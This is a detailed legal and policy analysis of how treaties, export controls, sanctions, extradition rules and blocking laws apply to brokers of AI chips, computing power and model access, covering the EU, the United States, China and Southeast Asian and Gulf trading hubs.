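No treaty in force specifically regulates the brokering of AI chips, computing power or model access. The closest instrument is a UN Security Council resolution from 2004, which could cover some AI chips because scientists can also use them to design nuclear weapons. National and EU brokering laws leave most of this brokering unregulated. The EU requires a licence for brokering dual-use goods only when it suspects certain military or weapons-related uses, and the American brokering licence is for arms.

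Treaties bind states, not private brokers, but a treaty can require a state such as the United Arab Emirates to pass a law that binds a dealer in Dubai. The table therefore lists which governments each instrument binds as well as which subjects it covers.

| Instrument | Does it cover brokering? | Does it cover AI chips, computing or models? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Yes | Some chips, where they could help make weapons of mass destruction | All UN members |
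| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 10 | Yes | No, only conventional arms | 118 parties, including China but not the United States |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms only, in voluntary guidelines | Some computers, chips and hacking software | Nobody legally; 42 states take part |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No | AI systems, but not who may obtain them | States that ratify it |
| UN cybercrime convention | Yes, for hacking tools and access credentials | Only where someone breaks into a computer system or sells the means to | States that ratify it |
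| Pall Mall Process | Yes, including brokers of exploits | Only as hacking tools | Nobody legally |

The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of the six that is specifically about AI. It requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not to limit who can buy chips and logins from brokers.

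### The closest fits

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to combat illicit brokering in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", and to control the export, re-export and financing of these items. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties apply even to countries that never agreed to them. It adopted the resolution less than three months after A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had used a trading company in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia.

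A note to UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The items must also be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. Advanced AI chips arguably qualify, since they are on the American control list and weapons laboratories run simulations on similar hardware.

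The definition doesn't specify whose national list counts. If the American list were enough, Washington could create duties for Malaysia by adding an item to it, which few governments would accept. Even if the chips qualify, the resolution requires only "appropriate" controls aimed at weapons of mass destruction, so a state could reasonably conclude that it has no duty to stop a broker from selling servers to a Chinese online retailer.

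The argument is even weaker for models. Since BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the US control list has had no entry for model weights. Weights therefore don't meet that part of the definition unless another list or arrangement covers them, even if the model might be useful to a weapons designer.

The UN cybercrime convention fits stolen technology better. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. When the convention opened for signature in October 2025, China signed it but the United States did not. The convention requires states to criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems, which would cover an intruder who copies model weights. Article 11 also requires them to criminalise selling passwords and other credentials if the seller intends the buyer to use them for such an offence. A broker who sells hijacked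 Claude accounts would probably fall within that article.

Article 11 less clearly covers a reseller who opened the accounts himself by giving a false country. The developer issued those passwords to him, so a prosecutor would have to show that the customer's access was unauthorised merely because it broke the developer's terms. The convention lets each state narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the offender got past security measures. The Council of Europe's older cybercrime convention, in force since 2004, has a similar article and does bind the United States, but it would leave American prosecutors with the same problem they have had since *Van Buren*.

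Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to curb irresponsible trade in commercial hacking tools. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice for states addresses a market that includes exploit brokers, so a firm like Operation Zero is an obvious target. A general-purpose model is not a hacking tool merely because it can write an exploit, though that ability reportedly prompted the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models. A model would be much closer to a hacking tool if its safeguards were disabled and a broker advertised it as a way to break into networks.

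### What the arms treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement leave out

Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires each party to regulate arms brokering under its jurisdiction, which may include making brokers register or obtain written permission. The treaty lists eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, and AI chips aren't among them. Another article covers some parts and components, but Article 10 applies only to the listed arms, so the duty to regulate brokers wouldn't cover even a broker of missile guidance chips.

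The treaty's membership also makes it less suitable for this purpose. The United Nations' status page for the *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists 118 parties, including China, which joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

The treaty could still be a useful template. Small Arms Survey's *Arms Trade Treaty Model Law* provides draft clauses for registering brokers, licensing their deals and making them keep records. A government could apply the same system to servers by changing the list of goods. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues, 2025) treats regulating brokers as a way to reduce the diversion of arms. Diversion is also the main American concern about chips.

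Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, but each state makes its own licensing decisions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites it as one of four export-control regimes that could offer lessons for AI. The paper describes a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter after one member refuses. Wassenaar's version is weak, because a member that approves a dual-use sale another member recently refused only has to report it.

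Its list also predates the current controls on AI chips. It rates computers mainly by their speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation, whereas AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Some AI servers may still exceed the limit, but a very powerful chip designed mainly for AI could score poorly. Members can change the list only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any change. China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

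### Brokering laws in the EU and the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls the brokering of dual-use goods as well as their export. The definition of brokering reproduced by EU Monitor covers arranging a purchase, sale or supply from one non-EU country to another, and buying or selling goods in one non-EU country for transfer to another. Someone who provides only transport, finance, insurance or general advertising is not a broker.

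A consultant in Berlin who introduces a Malaysian server dealer to a buyer in Shenzhen is therefore brokering. If the buyer were also in Malaysia and took delivery there, the consultant would not be brokering, because the servers wouldn't leave the country. Renting out computing time or selling a login also fits the definition poorly, because the customer doesn't receive the chip or the model.

Even when the consultant is a broker, he usually doesn't need a licence. Article 6 requires one for items on the EU's control list if the authorities inform him that the goods are or may be intended for certain uses. If he knows of such a use himself, he must notify the authorities, who decide whether he needs a licence. The uses include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and military use in a country under an arms embargo, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. Training a commercial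 chatbot is not one of them. Member states can extend the requirement to unlisted goods, but only for the uses named in the regulation.

The rule on military use may not even apply to China. Under the regulation, an arms embargo counts only if it comes from a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by European leaders. A broker who arranged a sale of chips to a Chinese maker of conventional weapons could therefore argue that the EU-wide rule didn't cover the sale.

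EU sanctions on Russia are much stricter. They generally ban brokering services for dual-use goods and other listed technology bound for Russia, even for civilian buyers. The EU therefore has a workable way to ban the brokering of AI chips to a whole country, but has chosen to use it for Russia and not China.

American arms-brokering law covers more conduct than the EU's dual-use rules, but it applies only to arms. Part 129 of the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covers people in the business of helping others make, export or transfer defence articles or services. Brokers must generally register and report each year, and many deals need advance approval. The rules cover Americans anywhere, foreigners in the United States, and foreign companies that Americans own or control. They also cover foreign-made weapons, so an American in Dubai may need approval to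 arrange a sale of Korean missiles to a Gulf state.

Commercial AI chips fall under BIS's rules because they are not defence articles. Those rules include no general brokering licence and no register of brokers, but they do regulate some brokering by Americans directly. BIS's ban on support for certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence services covers facilitating a shipment, and a related rule restricts American help to advanced Chinese chip factories. Otherwise, a broker is liable only if the underlying deal breaks the rules, for example because it lacks a required export licence.

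This difference matters in two situations. If an American in Dubai arranges a sale of foreign chips that BIS's rules don't cover, there is usually no export violation for him to assist. If he arranges a sale of Nvidia chips that are secretly bound for China, prosecutors must prove that he knew something was wrong. Under a registration system like the one for arms, they could charge him with unregistered brokering without proving where the chips went. A criminal case would still require proof that he acted willfully.

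Registration would also burden thousands of ordinary distributors, and it would not apply to foreign brokers that no American owns or controls. Singapore and Malaysia have their own brokering laws, which could cover some of these brokers.

### How proposed AI treaties would treat outsiders

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. By comparison, the threshold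 in BIS's November 2026 rule is equivalent to about 757 H100s.

Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A technical body would normally approve AI chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Transferring even ordinary advanced chips to a non-member would require the body's permission. The executive council would have to unanimously approve any transfer of chip-making equipment, even to another member, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw.

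The draft contains no article on brokers. A dealer in a member country who sells chips abroad would clearly need permission. But someone in that country who only introduced a seller in one non-member country to a buyer in another might not count as selling or transferring anything. To stop him, his government would have to rely on its general duty not to permit activities that materially advance superintelligence. A clause modelled on Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty would remove this uncertainty.

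The draft would still let non-members remotely rent chips located in member countries, since inspectors would monitor what those chips did. A compute broker could sublet capacity to a laboratory in a non-member country without undermining the treaty, as long as the laboratory ran only permitted work. The BIS rule instead depends on who the customer is, which gives brokers a reason to hide the customer's identity.

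This approach would work only if the monitoring were effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring devices inside the chips would take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would initially need continuous access to data centres. If that proved insufficient, they suggest that members could ban outsiders from renting chips or using models through an API. Access brokers would then matter much more, because a reseller in a member country could supply those outsiders.

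The draft treaty would let members use trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans against countries or companies working towards superintelligence. As a last resort, it authorises sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware, including in countries that never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't consented to it, so an attack on a non-member would need another legal basis. The draft cites self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack, and most governments would not regard training a model as one.

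Other proposals also borrow from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a non-proliferation treaty covering the most advanced chips. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and acquired nuclear weapons.

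Chip supplies to outsiders could also threaten the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a non-member that acquires enough chips to match the leading members' permitted training runs. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That period is based on the assumption that members can't reliably predict or prevent a build-up abroad. If they controlled brokers well enough to predict one, they could agree to a longer notice period, which would make the treaty more stable.

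Trager and colleagues propose using trade to pressure countries. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for meeting agreed safety standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other AI products to those jurisdictions. The idea resembles the FATF's assessments of countries' financial controls, but adds trade bans.

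Suppose a hub loses its certificate because its dealers keep re-exporting chips to uncertified countries. Its lawful cloud companies would lose access to chips too, and its exporters might lose customers abroad. These companies would have a strong reason to press their government to control the dealers. However, honest companies would suffer for their neighbours' conduct, and the threat would work only if the standards addressed re-exports.

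GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests starting the regime with a few major players. Trager and colleagues would also consider making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that didn't enforce them would be breaking the rules. They acknowledge that if one important market left, it could set off a series of departures. The bans would also treat some World Trade Organization members differently from others, so participating states would need to justify them under an exception, such as the one for essential security interests.

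### Would a trade ban draw countries in?

The usual precedent for such a ban is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosols. UNEP's *Article 4*, the protocol's current text on trade with non-parties, banned imports of the first controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals. Parties must refrain from giving new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals.

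In the 1987 text, which UNEP publishes, the export ban applied only to developing-country parties operating under a special provision. The parties later extended it to every party.

Rules like these are often meant to stop free riding, as *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* argues in the case of a plastics treaty. Otherwise, a factory could move to a country outside the treaty and sell its chemicals back to the members. Under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, countries that stayed out lost both supplies and customers. South Korea, which exported products made with CFCs, joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on importing many such products from non-parties began.

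Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but its trade ban wasn't the only reason. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to that fund. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, which made the phase-out cheaper. The timing therefore doesn't show how many countries would have joined because of the trade ban alone.

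Like CFCs, AI chips are physical goods that customs officers can seize and whose production a few companies control. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A group of governments that included the main producers could put countries that stayed out at a real disadvantage.

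The comparison works less well for access to a model. A customs officer can inspect a cylinder of refrigerant but not a question sent through a reseller's account. Members would have to rely on developers and cloud companies to identify their customers, and a broker inside a member country could still pass answers to someone outside. Governments could supervise the leading developers because there are few of them, but each may have millions of accounts.

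The Montreal Protocol parties faced a similar problem with products made using CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Article 4 required them to consider banning imports of these products from non-parties. In 1993 they concluded in Decision V/17 that a ban was not feasible. It is just as hard to tell from finished software whether an AI model was used to write it. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would therefore depend heavily on audits and suppliers' declarations. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control frameworks would have to evolve.

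Alternatives to CFCs made it cheaper for countries to join the Montreal Protocol, but substitutes may also have the opposite effect. Freely downloadable models make it easier to stay outside an AI treaty, because a country that loses access to Claude can run an open model on chips it already owns. Losing access would still matter if the open models were much worse than Claude, or if the country needed more chips to run them.

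The two trade bans also differ in purpose. A country could escape the Montreal restrictions by joining the protocol, or by proving that it complied without joining. A Chinese company has no comparable way out of American chip controls, because they depend largely on where its parent is headquartered. The controls may still slow Chinese AI development, but they can't draw China into an agreement unless Washington is willing to lift them in return. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes such an exchange, since China would be a founding member and could buy chips under supervision.

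## What stops enforcement in a country that has not joined the restrictions?

The United States can make a sale in Kuala Lumpur illegal under American law, but it cannot arrest the seller, search the office or seize the servers there unless Malaysia agrees. Malaysia has no duty to help enforce export controls it has not adopted, except where its treaties on extradition and legal assistance require it.

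### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers call a state's power to make rules **prescriptive jurisdiction** and its power to carry them out, for example by arrest or seizure, **enforcement jurisdiction**. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew the distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. Most lawyers now read that freedom more narrowly and expect a state to have a recognised connection with the conduct. Four such connections matter for brokers:

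- **Territory** covers conduct that takes place at least partly inside the state.
- **Nationality** covers the state's citizens and companies wherever they act.
- **Effects** covers foreign conduct that causes substantial harm inside the state. American courts developed this ground in cases against foreign cartels.
- **Protection** covers foreign threats to the state's security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency.

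A sanctions case against a foreign broker usually relies on a link to the sanctioning country's territory. In the CSE and Halkbank cases, banks in the United States had performed a service. Critics consider that link artificial when neither the payer nor the payee is American and the money only passes through a New York account. The link is stronger when a broker resells a model to a blocked customer, at least if the developer's computers are in the United States, because the forbidden service itself takes place there.

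Export controls on goods already abroad are harder to justify. If a Singaporean sells Taiwanese-made chips to a Malaysian buyer, the main link to the United States is the American technology used to design or make them. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Community replied that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the embargo. It found that the American rule could not be justified either as protecting the United States or by the exports' effects there. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982.

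The United States could still defend its chip controls on the ground of protection, since the chips may help a rival's armed forces. That argument is reasonable when the buyer is a military laboratory, but if it covered every sale that might strengthen a rival's economy, it would cover most trade. Some lawyers would add a new ground, "anti-evasion", to let a state pursue foreigners who help others get around its rules, but this isn't established law. The November 2026 rule on remote access raises the same problem because, as WilmerHale notes, it imposes obligations on data-centre operators outside the United States.

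### Are secondary sanctions lawful?

The best argument for secondary sanctions, even against foreigners whose dealings have no other American link, is that a state may decide who uses its market and banks. When the Treasury closes a Dubai bank's account in New York, it acts only in New York. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *International Sanctions* likewise finds no general ban on sanctions in international law, so lawyers must judge each measure separately.

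The best argument against secondary sanctions is that they use market access to force compliance that Washington could not require by law. A bank that must drop a lawful customer in Dubai or lose access to the dollar has little real choice. If this is allowed, limits on prescriptive jurisdiction would barely constrain any country with a large enough market. Ruys and Ryngaert's *Secondary Sanctions* concludes that at least some of these measures are of doubtful legality under customary law and treaties. But their summary for the law blog EJIL:Talk!, also titled *Secondary Sanctions*, accepts that a state may in principle limit foreigners' access to its own economic or financial system.

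That distinction seems right. Refusing to provide future banking services is the easiest measure to defend, and fining a foreigner for a deal with no American link is the hardest. Freezing property falls between them, because the property is within American reach but already belongs to someone else.

A court is unlikely to settle the question soon. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Iran relied instead on a 1955 treaty with the United States to challenge American sanctions, and in 2021 the court accepted jurisdiction. Most other governments have no such treaty.

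### Extradition and the Meng case

Extradition usually requires **dual criminality**, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. This is a serious obstacle in export cases. In 2010, a Paris court refused to extradite Majid Kakavand, an Iranian whom American prosecutors accused of buying electronics through a company in Malaysia and sending them to Iran. The court found that his conduct was not a crime under French law.

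Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, had less success with a similar argument. Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors alleged that in Hong Kong in 2013 she had misled an HSBC executive by describing Skycom, a company operating in Iran, as an ordinary business partner, although Huawei controlled it. HSBC's American subsidiary was clearing dollar payments for Huawei at the time, and the bank had recently agreed to pay well over a billion dollars after earlier sanctions violations. Prosecutors said her lies exposed the bank to new penalties.

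Meng replied that Canada had repealed its own ban on financial services for Iran. If she had told the same lie to a Canadian bank about business in Canada, she argued, the bank would have risked nothing, so there would have been no fraud. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected this argument in *United States v. Meng*, which NetEase's *孟晚舟案|Judgment-fulltext判决书全文* (2020) reproduces.

Canadian fraud law requires a dishonest act and a "deprivation", which can be a risk of financial loss. Holmes agreed with Meng that any real risk to HSBC came from American sanctions. But Canadian courts compare the essence of the conduct with Canadian law and do not look for identical statutes. Holmes held that the essence of this conduct was lying to a bank in a way that put it at risk, and that American sanctions were background explaining the risk. She added that Canada could prosecute someone who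 lied in Canada to an American bank and exposed it to the same penalties.

Her reasoning is harder to apply to brokers accused of exporting without a licence. She relied on a 1905 perjury case in which the judge imagined moving the accused to Canada along with the relevant foreign laws, except the law that defined the crime. In a fraud case, American export rules can explain why a deceived seller was at risk. In a case about exporting without a licence, the licence requirement is part of the definition of the crime, so a court following this approach could not borrow it from American law.

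The table applies her approach to brokers in a country that has no matching restriction. No court appears to have decided such a case involving AI.

| What the broker did | Would dual criminality be a problem? |
|---|---|
| Re-exported servers without an American licence but lied to nobody | Yes, probably |
| Lied to a chip seller about the destination and exposed it to American penalties | Probably not, because this resembles Meng's alleged fraud |
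| Lied to a model developer to hide a customer blocked by OFAC | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Lied to a developer to hide an unsanctioned Chinese customer, and paid in full | Possibly, because the developer may have risked no loss |
| Sold model weights that he had obtained by hacking | Probably not, because most countries criminalise hacking |

The fourth row describes the typical access broker. The Canadian government argued that Meng had deprived HSBC of the chance to make an informed decision, but Holmes required a link between the lie and a real risk of loss. A developer that loses only its choice of customer may struggle to show that link. It would have a better case if the broker knew that the customer was copying the developer's model to build a competitor.

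Prosecutors who want a hardware broker extradited therefore have a reason to add a fraud charge, even where export charges carry the same maximum sentence. But under the usual rule of **specialty**, they may try the person only for the offences on which the other country granted extradition, so if a court abroad approves only the fraud charge, they can't add the export charges later. China also doesn't extradite its own citizens, so a Chinese broker is at risk mainly when travelling abroad.

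Meng's case ended before Holmes ruled on extradition. On 24 September 2021, Meng entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if she met its conditions. She pleaded not guilty but accepted a statement of facts that largely supported the allegations, according to *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022). China had arrested two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, nine days after Meng's arrest, and released them immediately after her return. The White House denied any link between the agreement and their release. Even so, a government that receives an American request for a well-connected Chinese broker now has reason to worry about its own citizens in China.

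American agents could in theory seize a broker abroad without the host country's permission. In 1992, the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor after American drug agents had arranged his kidnapping. Mexico protested, and the United States would risk far more than it would gain by seizing a server dealer this way in a friendly country.

### Evidence and money abroad

Prosecutors can ask another government for evidence under a legal-assistance treaty. The United States has had such an agreement with China since 2001, but either side can refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty or security. A 2018 law also forbids people and companies in China to volunteer evidence or other help to foreign criminal proceedings without official approval.

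How much prosecutors need evidence from abroad depends on what the broker sells. If the broker resells access to an American developer's model, the developer already holds the payment details, connection records and questions from the reseller's accounts, though prosecutors may still need foreign records to identify the reseller's customers. In a hardware case, much more of the evidence may be abroad, including delivery records and the servers.

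American prosecutors can sometimes get foreign bank records without a treaty. The government may subpoena a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, and since 2021 the subpoena can also cover the bank's accounts elsewhere. In 2019, an appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean finance. The banks argued that Chinese law required the Americans to go through the legal-assistance agreement, but the trial judge had doubted that this would work and fined each bank $50,000 a day.

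Correspondent accounts can also help the government take a broker's money. If criminal proceeds are in a foreign bank that has an account in the United States, American law lets the government seize an equal sum from that account. The foreign bank then has to recover the money from its customer. This doesn't work for cash, property in Shenzhen or a yuan account at a bank with no American connection. Courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so an OFAC penalty may have little effect if the broker has no assets that the United States can reach.

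### Laws that forbid compliance

Some countries not only refuse to help enforce a foreign restriction but also forbid companies to obey it. China has adopted several such laws since 2020. Its 2021 blocking rules protect Chinese companies' dealings with "third-country parties", as Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* explains. The rules let the Commerce Ministry order people not to comply with a foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue.

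China expanded the system twice in the next five years. In March 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations to implement the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The regulations specify that officials' power to freeze property covers intellectual property. In April 2026, the council issued Decree 835, on foreign "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few new legal concepts in this decree and a companion decree on supply chains, but says they organise and selectively expand the existing tools.

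Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes how Decree 835 works. Officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct. If they decide it is, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Foreigners who promote it can be put on a Malicious Entity List and face asset freezes, fines and bans on trade with China. These penalties can extend to companies that a listed party controls or helps to run. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can also sue whoever complied with the foreign measure.

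China has a fair complaint about the breadth of American rules, but it does not reject extraterritorial law in general. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that Decree 835 expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction. In October 2025, China announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics. The requirements resembled American controls on foreign-made chips, and China suspended them a month later.

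On 2 May 2026, China's Commerce Ministry issued the first order under its blocking rules, which forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil. The ministry could issue a similar order if OFAC blocked an AI laboratory. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend processors, the ministry had already said that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

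The **EU blocking statute** of 1996 is narrower. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which include American measures on Cuba and Iran but not American controls on AI chips. A Frankfurt distributor can therefore refuse a Chinese customer because of BIS's rules without breaking the statute, although the customer may still have a claim for breach of contract.

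The EU's highest court also limited the statute's effect in 2021, in a case about Telekom Deutschland cancelling an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. The court held that the ban on complying with American sanctions can apply even if no American official has demanded compliance, and that a company may have to prove that it cancelled for another reason. But a judge must consider whether restoring the contract would expose the company to disproportionate losses. That helps companies with a large American business, which are the most likely to obey American sanctions.

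### Caught between two orders

Suppose OFAC blocks a laboratory in Shenzhen and China forbids compliance. A European bank has a branch in New York and a subsidiary in Shanghai that holds the laboratory's deposits. The subsidiary is a Chinese company, so it could face a lawsuit and penalties in China if it closes the account. If it keeps the account open, OFAC could treat the bank as assisting a blocked person and threaten the whole group's access to dollars.

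The bank can ask OFAC for a licence to keep serving the laboratory, or ask China for an exemption from the blocking order, but neither government has to agree. The bank might also close the account for an ordinary commercial reason, such as missing paperwork. That explanation would be safer if the bank treated other customers the same way. The case of the three Chinese banks suggests that an American court would consider the conflict with Chinese law but might still order the bank to comply.

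A cloud company could face a similar conflict over the November rule's limits on large rentals. If China identified the rule as improper, a Chinese tenant that lost its servers in Johor could sue the cloud company in China. The tenant could collect damages only if the company had assets there or in a country that would enforce the judgment, so a small Malaysian operator with no business in China would have little to fear from the Chinese government. US enforcement would be less of a threat to an operator that bought its equipment from Huawei and earned its income in yuan.

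### Politics

Politics can stop enforcement even when Washington can act alone, as it can when adding companies to its Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a June Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions. Reuters' unnamed sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

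One source told Reuters that officials had identified dozens of Chinese hardware brokers in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them. Unlike DeepSeek, these companies may be little known outside China, so American suppliers get no warning about them without a public listing. The argument for waiting is that China supplies most of the rare earths that American carmakers and defence companies need, and could restrict them again.

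China made its own threat in July, in a dispute over Moonshot AI. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3. He also alleged that it had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to TechCentral. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own design changes. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves.

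The United States has not shown complete restraint. It imposed sanctions in October over Google's AI secrets and listed Megaspeed in November. But all seven companies that BIS listed in November were in Southeast Asia, and acting against a broker in a third country may seem less provocative than listing a leading laboratory in China.

### The levers that remain

A broker abroad who can ignore an indictment still depends on suppliers. BIS can refuse licences for new chips, and a developer can close a reseller's accounts without government approval. These measures work best against businesses that need regular supplies, and do much less about a cluster that is already running, a stolen copy of a model's weights or a broker who can switch to Chinese products.

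BIS can also tighten restrictions on a company whose government won't let BIS officers inspect the premises. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the policy, which dates from October 2022. BIS allows 60 days before it begins to put the company on its Unverified List, which requires extra paperwork from suppliers. If the government still refuses after another 60 days, BIS can begin to move the company to the Entity List, which cuts off its American supplies.

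The Treasury can still threaten to cut banks off from dollars, but it must use that threat sparingly. Each time it cuts off a foreign bank, other banks have more reason to develop payment routes that avoid the United States.

The November rule adds a threat against whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or downgrade their status under American export controls. It may also put foreigners involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS's summary of the rule does not define "tolerate evasion". A country with no law against re-exporting Nvidia chips might be protecting smugglers or just disagree with American policy.

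Threats to restrict chip licences are more credible than threats to restrict imports, because BIS already controls chip exports. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS no general power over imports, so restricting a country's goods would probably require another statute and might violate World Trade Organization rules. A threatened government could adopt its own licence requirement for AI chips. That would also make extradition easier, because unlicensed re-export would then be a crime in both countries.

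## How do Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and the UAE treat brokers?

All four hubs enforce UN sanctions, but none enforces American sanctions or export controls as such. Apart from UN sanctions, a broker mainly has to worry about local law. Singapore prosecutes brokers who lie to their suppliers, and Malaysia requires a permit before American AI chips leave the country. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promised Washington that it will prevent diversion, and has received large supplies of chips. Hong Kong's government publicly rejects foreign sanctions, although banks there often follow them.

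The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Singapore | Hong Kong | Malaysia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions it enforces | UN, and its own on Russia | UN only | UN, and a national terrorism list | UN, and a national terrorism list |
| Permit to broker AI chips between two foreign countries | Only for suspected use in weapons of mass destruction | Generally none, but a ban on helping such weapons programmes | Doubtful unless the chips are on its strategic list | Doubtful for ordinary commercial chips |
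| Must banks freeze the assets of someone only OFAC has listed? | No | No | No | No |
| Main action on AI chips | Fraud or money-laundering charges against five people and six companies | No known prosecution | Exit permits and planned disclosure rules | Security commitments in exchange for chips |
| Most at stake | Chips for local firms, and its reputation as a trading hub | Access to dollars | Data-centre investment | Chips for its national AI companies |

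### Singapore

In February 2025 a Singapore minister told Parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. He added that companies should still take those controls into account. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued with the trade ministry that April, warned businesses not to use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. It promised action only under Singapore's own laws, against "fraudulent or dishonest practices". A broker who told its suppliers that its servers were going to Shenzhen would therefore face less risk under the advisory than one who lied about the destination.

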